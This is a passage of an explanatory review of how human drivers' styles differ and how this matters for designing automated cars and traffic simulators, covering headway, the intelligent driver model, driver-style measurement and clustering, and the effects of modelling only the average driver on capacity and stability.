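# The variety of human driving styles and the design of automated cars

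## What is a driving style, and what would it mean for a car to drive like a human?

People drive differently. On the same motorway at the same hour, one driver goes 100 km/h and leaves a long gap ahead, another goes 140 and follows closely, and most do something in between. The same person may also drive slowly on Sunday and hurry on Monday morning. Traffic researchers call this variety heterogeneity and the habits behind it driving styles.

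An automated car is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates, with or without a human supervisor. Its engineers have to decide how fast it goes, how much room it leaves and how hard it brakes, so it has a driving style even if nobody thought of it that way. Engineers have mostly chosen one style for everybody. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) observed in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* that current driving functions represent an averaged driver with fixed parameters. Researchers are increasingly studying whether automated cars should instead reproduce some of the variety of human drivers, and if so, which drivers they should imitate. They borrow concepts from road-safety psychology, traffic physics and machine learning, which do not always use the same terms.

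### Driving style and driving skill

The idea of a driving style is older than the term. In 1949 Tillmann and Hobbs interviewed taxi drivers, some of them during taxi trips. The drivers with many accidents honked a lot and raced other cars away from the lights, while those with few were courteous and expected other people to make mistakes. Tillmann and Hobbs concluded that "a man drives as he lives". Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015) describe this study in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* and list nine later definitions of driving style. One defines it as the dynamic behaviour of a driver on the road, which is too broad to single anything out.

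Their own definition is better. It describes a driving style as a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers. The behaviour must therefore recur from trip to trip and distinguish some people from others. Slowing down on ice is not a style, because the ice explains it, though slowing down much earlier than other people do on the same ice might be.

Several older definitions also required the driver to choose the style. Sagberg and colleagues drop that condition, which makes their definition the useful one for automated cars. A driver who follows too closely out of unexamined habit has a style as much as one who does it on purpose, but may be unable to describe it to an engineer. Haselberger and colleagues report that most drivers do not know their own preferred settings.

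*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) lists choice of speed, distance to the car in front, overtaking, and the tendency to break traffic rules as parts of a driving style. It describes the most common scale as running from defensive to aggressive. Aggressive drivers leave smaller gaps than defensive drivers and accelerate and brake more sharply. They need not be angry to count as aggressive in this sense, and questionnaires about driving style treat anger separately, along with anxiety and carelessness.

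Skill is a driver's ability to take in information and control the vehicle, such as how soon they spot a hazard or how precisely they hold a lane. Style is what they habitually do with that ability, so even a novice may tailgate. Haselberger and colleagues treat the two as independent, while Sagberg and colleagues argue that style depends partly on skill, which seems closer to the truth for people. A driver who finds merging difficult will tend to wait for bigger gaps, and after some years this becomes a habit. Skill and style are easier to separate in software, since an engineer can change a car's following distance without changing its sensors or reaction time.

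### Differences between drivers and within one driver

If Anna usually follows one second behind the car in front and Ben usually follows two seconds behind in the same traffic, the difference is between-driver variation. Within-driver variation is a change in one person's driving, such as Anna following at one second when she is late and a second and a half when she is not. In *Driving Heterogeneity in Traffic Flow Theory*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation, Yao (2026) calls these inter-driver and intra-driver heterogeneity, and also separates tendencies that last for months or years from passing states, such as distraction or fatigue on a single trip.

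Variation in one person's driving can be systematic. Sagberg and colleagues allow that a driver may have several styles, each tied to particular conditions. Someone who is always pushy in town and always relaxed on the motorway would then have two consistent habits. A short recording is not enough to show whether a behaviour is habitual. A driver who keeps close to the car ahead for ten recorded minutes may be a habitual tailgater or a cautious person in a hurry.

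### Time headway and time to collision

Nearly every study of how people drive uses time headway, which is the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed. In *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, Green warns that researchers and engineers measure this distance differently. Researchers who study drivers measure the clear space between the two cars, because that is the room a driver has to react in. Highway engineers measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the leading car. At 96 km/h, a gap of 26.8 metres is a headway of 1.0 second by the first definition and, if the leading car is 4.7 metres long, 1.17 seconds by the second. Papers often fail to state which definition they use.

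The usual advice is to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. *Headway times and road safety* (2012), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, bases this on reaction time, since the great majority of drivers can react within two seconds. It also cites measurements on a Dutch motorway, where cars travelling at about 90 km/h or more kept an average headway of less than one second. German driving schools teach a distance in metres of half the speedometer reading, or 1.8 seconds. According to *Aggression im Straßenverkehr*, a German article on aggression in traffic, people generally perceive a gap as aggressive only when it is below a quarter of the reading, or 0.9 seconds. The average headway in the Dutch measurements was close to that threshold.

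Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. If a car at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) is 40 metres behind a lorry at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The headway is 40 metres divided by 30 metres per second, or about 1.3 seconds.

If the lorry then speeds up to 108 km/h, the headway is still 1.3 seconds, but the gap stops shrinking, so there is no time to collision. There would be none even at a gap of five metres. Headway therefore shows how little room a driver is habitually content with, which time to collision misses because it measures how urgent a particular moment is.

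### The intelligent driver model

Researchers also need a way to turn a style into motion. The formula that comes up most often in this field is the intelligent driver model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration of a following car at each instant from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the speed difference Δv, which is positive when the follower is closing in:

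acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s∗/s)²]

s∗ = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

On an empty road, the gap s is so large that the last term in the bracket is effectively zero. The car accelerates from a standstill at its maximum rate, a. At half its desired speed v₀, it still accelerates at fifteen sixteenths of a, because one half to the fourth power is one sixteenth. At the desired speed, its acceleration reaches zero.

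The other term accounts for traffic by comparing the driver's desired gap, s∗, with the actual gap, s. When the two are about equal, the car roughly holds its speed. When the actual gap is too small, the car brakes, and the term grows quickly as the gap shrinks: halving the gap quadruples the term.

The desired gap has three parts: a distance s₀ that remains at a standstill, a distance vT that grows with speed, and an extra margin for closing on a slower car. If s₀ is 2 metres and T is 1.5 seconds, a driver going 20 metres per second behind a car at the same speed wants a gap of 2 + 30 = 32 metres. If the car in front is 5 metres per second slower, and a and b are 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared, the margin adds about 41 metres, which more than doubles the desired gap.

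That margin also makes the braking "intelligent". Suppose the car approaches a red light at 20 metres per second. From 200 metres away, a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared would stop it in time. Ignoring the smaller terms, the formula gives only about 0.7, so the car brakes softly at first. From 100 metres away, the necessary deceleration is 2 and the formula gives about 2.7, so the car brakes harder than necessary until the situation is back under control. In both cases the deceleration moves gradually towards b, the value the driver finds comfortable.

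The typical motorway values below are from the textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, and the remarks on real drivers are from *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a page that accompanies an online traffic simulation.

| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h | depends on road and limit |
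| T | time headway the driver keeps when following | 1.0 s | from 2 s down to 0.8 s and below |
| a | strongest acceleration the driver uses | 1.0 m/s² | 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² |
| b | braking the driver finds comfortable | 1.5 m/s² | around 2 m/s² |
| s₀ | gap at a standstill | 2 m | roughly the same for everyone |

The first four parameters describe driving style. Careful drivers have a high T, while pushy drivers combine a low T with high values of v₀, a and b. But the parameters can vary independently. The textbook chapter describes a driver who is "sluggish, yet tailgating", slow to pick up speed and still too close to the car in front. A single scale from defensive to aggressive therefore can't capture every style, because styles vary in at least four dimensions.

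The model covers following within a lane but not changing lanes. It has no reaction time and no misjudgements, so it describes adaptive cruise control (the feature that holds a set speed and following distance) more closely than a person. The textbook chapter changes only the desired speed between motorway and city, on the assumption that someone who drives aggressively in one place also does so in the other. The formula alone cannot support that claim about people. The simulations from 2000 reproduced the patterns of congestion with identical parameters for every vehicle, though Treiber and colleagues wrote that a closer numerical match would need different types of drivers and vehicles, or an extra term in the desired gap.

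### How software learns to drive, and who supervises it

An engineer can set the IDM's five parameters by hand. But the neural networks in much of today's driving software have far too many parameters for that, so they have to learn the values through training.

Imitation learning trains a model to copy what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and infers a reward that would explain it, such as how much comfort a driver will give up to save a minute. An end-to-end driving model is one neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, whereas older designs use separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers can train such a network by imitation,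 reinforcement or both. Unlike the IDM, it has no parameter T that someone could increase to leave a larger gap to the car ahead for a nervous passenger.

Automated cars also differ in who is responsible for the driving. The standard classification, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. Up to level 2, the human driver remains in charge even while the car steers, brakes and accelerates (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*). From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving, though a level 3 car can still require a human to take over. A level 4 car drives without a human driver under limited conditions. Unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, someone supervising a level 2 car can take the wheel if they dislike how it is driving.

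### Three uses for variety

Researchers have different reasons for wanting automated driving to be more varied or more human. Many want to suit the passenger, so the information they need is about that one person. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, assume that people who use an automated car will expect its style to resemble their own, and they represent each user's style as a point on a continuous scale.

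Other researchers put the people outside the car first. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that road users expect certain patterns from one another, including slight changes of speed that signal a willingness to cooperate, and that a car that follows those patterns is easier to read. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios*, list both predictability and personal style among the advantages of human-like driving. The two can diverge, because keeping short gaps to suit a passenger does not help the driver in front.

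The remaining use is in simulators, where developers test driving software in simulated traffic and vary the style of the surrounding vehicles rather than that of the automated car. In Vissim, a widely used traffic simulator, selecting a driving style changes the accelerations, braking, gaps and speeds of the traffic around the test vehicle. PTV Group's *Impact of preconfigured traffic behavior*, a page of the Vissim manual, cautions that this gives realistic encounters between individual vehicles but does not capture the behaviour of traffic as a whole. Bad driving habits are useful in a simulator because testing software only among polite drivers would be too easy.

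### Four meanings of "human-like"

The phrase "drives like a human" is imprecise because human drivers differ. If five of the ten drivers on a road keep a headway of 0.8 seconds and the other five keep 2.0 seconds, it is unclear what headway a human-like car should keep.

The car could drive like the average driver and keep a time gap of 1.4 seconds, which nobody on that road does. Default settings often amount to this. The documentation for openPASS, an open-source driving simulator from Eclipse, lists a driver model that gives every simulated driver a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared unless the user changes these values.

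Or a fleet of cars could be like the whole population, with half of them keeping a gap of 0.8 seconds and half keeping 2.0. A single car could reproduce this mix only by changing its behaviour from one trip to the next, and its passengers might find that odd.

A car could also drive to suit its passenger, leaving a gap of 0.8 seconds to the car ahead for one owner and 2.0 seconds for another. This can mean following the passenger's usual preferences or what they want on a particular trip. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a neural network that adapts to both long-term preferences and short-term instructions about style. To test the instructions, the researchers showed people short clips of the same scene driven in conservative, neutral and aggressive ways, and asked whether the behaviour matched the intended style.

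Finally, the car could drive like a good driver, and keep 2.0 seconds whoever is inside. The 2025 paper on safety-first decision making leans towards this meaning, because it equates being human-like with sensitivity, flexibility, adaptability and social awareness, which few tired drivers show. Zhang and colleagues separate the human factors that help safety, such as experience, from those that harm it, such as emotional disturbance. Recordings of traffic can supply what the other three meanings need, which is the average, the spread and the habits of one person, but for this fourth meaning somebody also has to decide which of the recorded drivers were good.

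## How much do human drivers differ, and how are the differences measured?

Researchers can measure driving style by asking drivers about it, recording how they drive, or using an algorithm to sort the recordings into groups. These methods can give different results for the same driver, and each leaves something out.

### Questionnaires

The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory (MDSI) is a 44-item questionnaire about people's habits and feelings while driving. It covers four broad styles: patient and careful, angry and hostile, reckless and careless, and anxious. Everyone gets a score on every style, so a person can be both careful and anxious. The original version divides the four into eight narrower styles, which a study of 364 people in the Netherlands and Belgium reduced to six. An older questionnaire, the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, covers errors and violations but not good habits.

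A questionnaire can cover years of driving in all kinds of conditions, and it can include questions about anxiety, which a camera does not record. But it does not produce a headway in seconds that an engineer could set, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Haselberger and colleagues encountered this second problem when they gave a German version to 62 drivers. When they assigned each driver to the style with the highest score, 87% were classed as "careful", which did not match the impressions of the co-drivers who had sat beside them. The researchers then rescored the same answers relative to the rest of the sample, and all six styles appeared among both the men and the women.

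### What drivers say and what they do

The same study tested how well the answers predict real driving. The 62 drivers (45 men and 17 women, aged 20 to 70) filled in the questionnaire at home. Each then drove a Porsche Cayenne fitted with sensors around a 71.9-kilometre route near Kempten in southern Germany, which took about an hour. A co-driver gave directions but no other instructions.

Haselberger and colleagues focused on steering, which most earlier studies had neglected, in 49 curves on rural roads. They calculated 180 measures for each driver, including sideways acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), distance from the middle of the lane and the tendency to cut curves. Of the 1,080 possible correlations between these measures and six style scores, 31 were significant at the 1% level after controlling for age and gender.

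Chance alone would produce about 11 correlations, so the questionnaire scores do have some relation to how people drive. But the count of 31 overstates that relation. Fifteen of the correlations involve the anxious score, and eight of those are different summaries of one finding, that anxious drivers take curves with less sideways acceleration. The strongest correlation, 0.47, is between the risky score and how widely a driver's forward acceleration and braking vary. It accounts for about 22% of the differences between people. The careful score correlated only with the minimum sideways acceleration, and the main measure of curve cutting correlated with none of the six scores.

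Haselberger and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire has predictive value for real driving. This is a fair conclusion about groups of drivers, but a car that used its owner's answers to choose its line through a bend would often choose a different line from the owner's. Passengers may be no better at describing how they would like to be driven. The study is also limited because everyone drove only once, in an unfamiliar car, with an observer in the next seat.

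### Recorded trajectories

The alternative is to record people's driving and calculate features from it, such as mean speed, hardest braking or shortest headway. Researchers have not agreed on which features to use. In their review of the field, *Driving heterogeneity identification using machine learning*, Yao, Calvert and Hoogendoorn (2025) counted 61 studies that used speed, 57 that used acceleration and 21 that used braking. One study derived 117 features from three acceleration signals.

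The recording method also affects what researchers can learn. In a simulator, every driver can face the same situation, but the situation is artificial. Cameras above a road capture thousands of people driving normally, but researchers don't know who the drivers are or why some are in a hurry. Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation*, point out that most models of style use only signals from the driver's own car, although weather, road type and oncoming traffic all change how people drive.

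Much of the research on how drivers differ uses NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US government project that filmed traffic on two motorways, US-101 and I-80, and two city streets, Lankershim Boulevard and Peachtree Street. Software extracted each vehicle's position from the video ten times per second. On I-80, seven cameras covered about 500 metres of road and recorded 5,648 vehicles in three 15-minute periods. NGSIM includes thousands of drivers, far more than the datasets that companies collect with a few test cars, but it follows each driver for only a minute or two.

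Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, used all four sites to examine how much drivers differ. They calculated each driver's average acceleration, average braking and shortest headway, leaving out drivers who never came within five seconds of the car ahead. They show the spread in histograms but do not quantify it. The histograms of average acceleration have one peak for each motorway and apparently several for the city streets. The headway histograms have a peak at zero seconds, which they attribute to data errors.

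The researchers also fitted the intelligent driver model to each driver by finding the five parameters that best reproduced the recorded speeds. Individual parameters reproduced the speeds significantly better than one set shared by all drivers at a site. To check whether the differences came from noise in the fitting, they fitted the same drivers several times and measured how much the results varied. If all drivers were alike, about 95% of the fitted values would have fallen within two standard deviations of the shared value, but fewer did.

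This is good evidence that drivers differ, but weaker evidence of how. Even with separate parameters for each driver, the model reproduced the recorded speeds poorly, and its values for maximum acceleration are especially doubtful. Some of the spread may come from using a formula that doesn't describe the drivers well.

### Why a bell curve may not be enough

Kujanpää and colleagues advise against simulating varied traffic by fitting a bell curve (a normal distribution) to each driver parameter and drawing every simulated driver from those curves. A parameter's values across drivers can form several peaks, or include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

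In the earlier example, half the drivers keep a headway of 0.8 seconds and half keep 2.0, so the mean is 1.4 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.6. A bell curve with those values puts 38% of the simulated drivers between 1.1 and 1.7 seconds, where there are no real drivers. It also gives about 1% of them a negative headway, which is physically impossible. If a few people tailgate far more closely than the rest, a bell curve produces too few of them, and those drivers matter most in a safety test. If people with short headways also tend to accelerate hard, drawing each parameter separately loses that connection.

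### Errors in the NGSIM data

The acceleration results are less trustworthy than the rest. Kujanpää and colleagues write that they counted only moments when a car's speed rose by at least 2 metres per second from one frame to the next. The frames are a tenth of a second apart, so the car would have to accelerate at 20 metres per second squared or more, which no ordinary car can do. Yet at three of the four sites, at least 98% of drivers had such moments. Unless the filter is described incorrectly, it was picking out measurement errors.

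Errors of that size arise easily. Suppose frames are a tenth of a second apart and the software places a car 10 centimetres too far forward in one of them. The car's calculated speed is then 1 metre per second too high just before that frame and 1 metre per second too low just after it. This drop of 2 metres per second in a tenth of a second appears as a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, even though the driver may not have braked.

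*Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) warns that the speeds and accelerations should not be used without smoothing, because calculating them greatly amplifies the noise in the recorded positions. In one quarter-hour of raw US-101 data, more than 11% of the accelerations exceed 3 metres per second squared, whether the car is speeding up or slowing down, which *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) judges unrealistic.

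Smoothing can't correct every error in the data. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares the I-80 data with the original video and finds a vehicle mislabelled as another after a lane change, as well as errors at almost every shockwave, a wave of braking that travels back through the traffic. Differences in braking style would also show most clearly at shockwaves. Headway measurements should be less affected, since they depend on position and speed but not on acceleration.

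### Sorting drivers with k-means

Features describe each driver as a row of numbers, but many researchers want a word such as "aggressive" instead. To assign such labels, they often use k-means, an algorithm that groups drivers with similar numbers.

The researcher first chooses the features, for example mean speed and mean headway, and puts them on a common scale. Otherwise speed, which varies by tens of kilometres per hour, would outweigh headway, which varies by a second or two. The researcher also chooses the number of groups, which is the k in the method's name.

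The algorithm then places k centres among the drivers, often at random, and assigns each driver to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of its drivers, reassigns everyone, and repeats this until no driver changes group. The groups have no names until the researcher looks at their averages and decides, for example, that the group with short headways and hard braking is the aggressive one.

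Suppose nine drivers have headways of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and so on up to 2.4 seconds, and the researcher asks for three groups.

| Round | Centres (seconds) | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 1.0, 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.8, 1.3, 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.4 |

The algorithm stops after the third round, with two aggressive, three normal and four conservative drivers. But if the centres start at 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, it stops at once with three drivers in each group. The driver at 1.2 seconds is then labelled aggressive instead of normal, though the driving is the same. Careful analysts run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the tightest grouping, which here is the one with equal groups.

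That solves the problem of bad starts, but these nine drivers were evenly spaced, so there were no groups to find. The algorithm returned three groups because the researcher had set that number. The group names are also relative to the sample, so a driver labelled normal among commuters in a hurry might be labelled aggressive among pensioners.

Researchers often reuse the labels as training data. The review by Yao and colleagues describes a study that used k-means to sort 30 participants into cautious, moderate and aggressive drivers, then trained a model to recognise those three styles. A model trained this way learns to reproduce the grouping, including anything arbitrary in it.

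### Breaking driving into action patterns

Averages over a whole recording also hide what a driver did from one moment to the next. Yao, Calvert and Hoogendoorn, researchers in Delft, tried to fix this in *Identification of Driving Heterogeneity using Action-chains* (2023) by dividing driving into short "action phases". The method tracks speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. Throughout a phase, each of these variables either rises, falls, stays high or stays low. For instance, a driver's speed might fall while the other three stay steady.

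The researchers then worked out which phase usually follows which, and scored each driver by how far their sequence departed from the usual one. In the NGSIM data, the average score was 0.10 on I-80, where three drivers stood out, and 0.08 on US-101, where four did, according to Yao's dissertation. A driver with a high score is unusual but not necessarily aggressive, since someone exceptionally gentle in pushy traffic could also get one.

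There are too many kinds of phase to interpret one by one, so the Delft researchers clustered them into broader patterns in *Driving pattern interpretation based on action phases clustering* (Yao, Calvert and Hoogendoorn, 2024). They found six patterns on I-80: catching up, keeping away and maintaining distance, each in a stable and an unstable form. Two of these were missing on US-101, where drivers had already seemed more alike.

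For the dissertation, Yao used a larger dataset from Lyft, the ride-hailing company, and replaced distance with time headway. The recordings of 3,000 drivers yielded 18,800 phases averaging about 2.5 seconds. Yao again found six patterns, but a different set: slow down, speed up, hold speed, follow behind, fall behind and catch up.

The choice of six groups has only weak support. Yao based it partly on the silhouette score, which compares how close each item is to its own group and to the nearest other group, and reaches 1 when the groups are perfectly separate. With k-means-style clustering, the score was 0.44 for four groups, 0.45 for five, 0.46 for six and 0.38 for seven, so six groups scored better than seven but only slightly better than four or five.

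Yao also trained a neural network that recognised the six patterns with 94% accuracy in driving it had not seen before. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network had learned to apply the short rule that produced the labels. For example, the rule labels a segment "fall behind" if headway grows.

Still, the patterns are useful for comparing people. Yao shows several drivers in the same kind of situation, following at a short, steady headway, where some speed up and others slow down. Averages over a whole trip would obscure that difference, though a few seconds of driving cannot show whether it is a habit.

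### How much one driver varies

Researchers need repeated observations of the same person in similar conditions to separate variation within drivers from variation between them. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) analyses car-following measurements in which the same drivers faced the same situation repeatedly. About 75% of the remaining variation came from stable differences between drivers, and 25% from the same driver responding differently from one occasion to the next.

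*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, supports this. Stable differences between drivers account for 52% to 61% of the variance in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions, such as the share of automated trucks on the road, account for only 2% to 10%. The remaining variance, roughly 30% to 45%, comes from changes within a driver that the conditions do not explain.

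Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites work that found fluctuations in car-following came mainly from drivers' own inconsistency. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) compares the intelligent driver model with three recorded drives and attributes a large part of the difference to drivers changing their behaviour during the drive.

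Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study measures. A person's average headway over a drive can be very stable even though the headway varies constantly, so a study of averages will mostly find differences between people, while a study of moment-to-moment fluctuations will mostly find inconsistency within each person. The method of calculation also matters. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) compares the two kinds of variation in a corrected version of the I-80 data. With the intelligent driver model, between-driver variance is 5.9 times the within-driver variance under one calibration method and 0.6 times under another, so the within-driver share is 14% or 62% for the same traffic.

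The experiments probably also understate how much a person's driving varies in ordinary life. Participants drive the same simulated road several times in an afternoon, so their runs don't capture changes in circumstance, such as being late for work one day and on holiday another.

Kujanpää and colleagues used the NGSIM data for a small test of whether drivers are consistent over a short time. They cut drivers' trajectories in half and fitted the intelligent driver model to each half. Among the longest trajectories, the two halves of one drive were more alike than the drives of two different people, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference disappeared among the shorter trajectories. Even the positive result is hard to interpret, since both halves come from the same car in the same traffic within a minute or two.

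Drivers also differ in how consistent they are. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) compares people who drove the same vehicle, so the car cannot explain the differences. Most of the mild drivers kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Of the four drivers who varied most, three were from the normal group and one was from the "dynamic" group, the study's name for sporty drivers.

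Deviations from a driver's usual behaviour also last for several seconds. In the repeated measurements from 2026, a driver's deviation at one moment correlated at 0.57 with the deviation five seconds later, which random jitter would not produce. A driver who is closer than usual to the car ahead will therefore probably still be closer than usual a few seconds later.

### Driving in an aggressive state

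Mood is an obvious reason for a person to drive differently from one day to the next. The most precise figures come from *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance* (Su, Woodman and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 34 earlier studies with 1,731 participants in total.

Aggressive driving was 5.32 km/h faster than driving in the control groups (95% confidence interval 3.27 to 7.37 km/h), based on eight studies with 639 participants. It also involved 2.51 times more errors, such as breaking traffic rules (confidence interval 1.32 to 3.71), but this estimate comes from only five studies with 136 participants.

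The difference in speed is small compared with the gap between a driver who cruises at 100 km/h and one who cruises at 140, but the difference in errors is large. An aggressive state may therefore affect how well someone drives more than how fast. However, these figures do not cleanly measure how much a single driver varies, because a comparison with a control group can mix the effect of the state with differences between the people.

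### Are "aggressive", "normal" and "conservative" real groups?

The three labels could describe distinct kinds of driver, or they could divide a continuum, as "short", "medium" and "tall" do. If the kinds are distinct, there should be gaps between the groups, different studies should find the same number of groups, and drivers should mostly stay in the same group.

The evidence that drivers fall into separate groups is weak. On the two NGSIM motorways, the distribution of average acceleration has a single peak. On the city streets it shows signs of several peaks, but only about half the drivers on Peachtree Street provided any data for that measure, and the measure is suspect. The silhouette scores in the Delft work are also well short of clear separation, and they describe moments of driving rather than drivers.

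The number of driving styles varies between studies. The 2025 review lists classifications with two, three and four styles, and one with more than 20. It also notes that researchers set the thresholds subjectively and that driving profiles do not always have clear boundaries. Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues make the same criticism of dividing drivers into defensive, moderate and aggressive, and prefer to predict measured quantities such as distance from the lane centre.

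Drivers also do not reliably stay in one group. In the simulator experiment in *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 of 23 participants kept the same label throughout. Eight moved between moderate and either aggressive or conservative, and two moved between aggressive and conservative. *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* follows 17 simulator drivers through a single trip. Most were cautious at the beginning and end and more aggressive in the middle, although four of them drove aggressively often enough to stand out. Labels also depend on the time of day. *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics*, a study of ride-hailing drivers in China, clusters drivers separately for each period because they differed most at night and least during rush hour, when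 traffic limited how they could drive.

A continuum fits these findings better. In a simulator study, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017), *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, found that people who followed closely had to correct their speed abruptly, while those who hung back drove smoothly. The researchers call these styles "intensive" and "calm". The two can be seen as ends of a single scale, with drivers falling anywhere between them. This trade-off doesn't capture every difference, since even the intelligent driver model allows for drivers who follow closely but accelerate slowly.

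A classifier's high accuracy does not show that driving styles reflect different kinds of people. The 2025 review reports models that recognise driving styles with accuracies above 90%, but a model can score that well just by learning where someone drew the line between styles. A program could sort adults into short, medium and tall with perfect accuracy if it had their heights and the two cut-offs.

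## What goes wrong when a car or a simulator models only the average driver?

Three drivers are enough to show when an average is harmless and when it misleads. They are following other cars on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and they differ only in the time headway they want: 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. On an empty road each would drive at 33.3 metres per second, and each stops 2 metres behind the car in front. In the intelligent driver model, a driver holds a steady speed when

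gap = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

The square root is about 0.83 here, so the three gaps are about 27, 48 and 69 metres. The average driver, with a headway of 1.5 seconds, leaves 48 metres.

Suppose a car on the slip road needs a gap of 30 metres to merge. The average driver always leaves enough room, but one real driver in three leaves only 27 metres. An engineer who tested the merging software only among average drivers would never see what it does when the gap is too small. Conversely, a lorry that needs 55 metres would never be able to merge among average drivers, although one real driver in three leaves 69 metres.

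The three drivers' headways in this example have a modest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.57 seconds. When Yao fitted the model to 2,744 filmed cases of one car following another, the headways had a mean of 1.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.94 seconds, though some of that spread is probably fitting error. Real drivers also brake for a merging car or close the gap to keep it out, so the size of the gap alone does not determine whether the car gets in.

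### When the average is good enough

Modelling only the average driver gives the right figure for the number of cars a lane can carry at a constant speed. If every car is 5 metres long, the three drivers take up an average of about 53 metres of road each, and about 1,700 cars pass per hour. Three copies of the average driver take up the same total length, so the same number of cars pass per hour.

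This works because the gap grows linearly with the headway T, but the gap does not vary linearly with the desired speed. Suppose two drivers both want a headway of 1.5 seconds, but their desired speeds are 28 and 38.6 metres per second, which average 33.3. At 25 metres per second, the formula gives them gaps of about 65 and 44 metres. Their mean gap is 54 metres, compared with 48 if both had the average desired speed, and throughput is 11% lower.

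A model of only the average driver also fails when a queue dissolves. *Microsimulations of Freeway Traffic Including Control Measures* attributes the loss of capacity after a jam mainly to drivers who accelerate too slowly as they leave it. In a single lane, one slow starter holds up everyone behind, and a quick starter further back cannot make up for it.

In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) simulated a line of cars behind a lead car whose speed ranged from 0 to 90 km/h. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drove each following car, with a desired time gap of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds.

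| Share of cars at 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 s | Mean time gap | Capacity (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 1.3 s | 1,773 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 1.5 s | 1,716 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 1.5 s | 1,683 |
| 34% / 33% / 33% | 1.5 s | 1,632 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 1.7 s | 1,508 |

Lengthening the mean gap from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds has the largest effect, reducing capacity by up to 12%. But spreading the gaps around an unchanged mean of 1.5 seconds also reduces capacity, by between 2% and 5%. These are single figures without error margins, so the smaller reduction may be due to chance. In an older simulation, described in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009), varying four of the model's parameters by up to 20% around unchanged averages also slightly lowered the mean maximum flow and made it less predictable.

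### Does variety calm traffic waves or cause them?

In dense traffic, one driver may brake slightly, the next a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop for no visible reason. The braking has then grown into a stop-and-go wave. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026), in *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, proved that variety in time gaps makes a line more stable. The simplest version of their model has drivers on a ring road who respond to their own speed and gap, but not directly to the speed of the car ahead. Long waves die out if

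(mean time gap)² + variance of the time gaps ≥ 2/k

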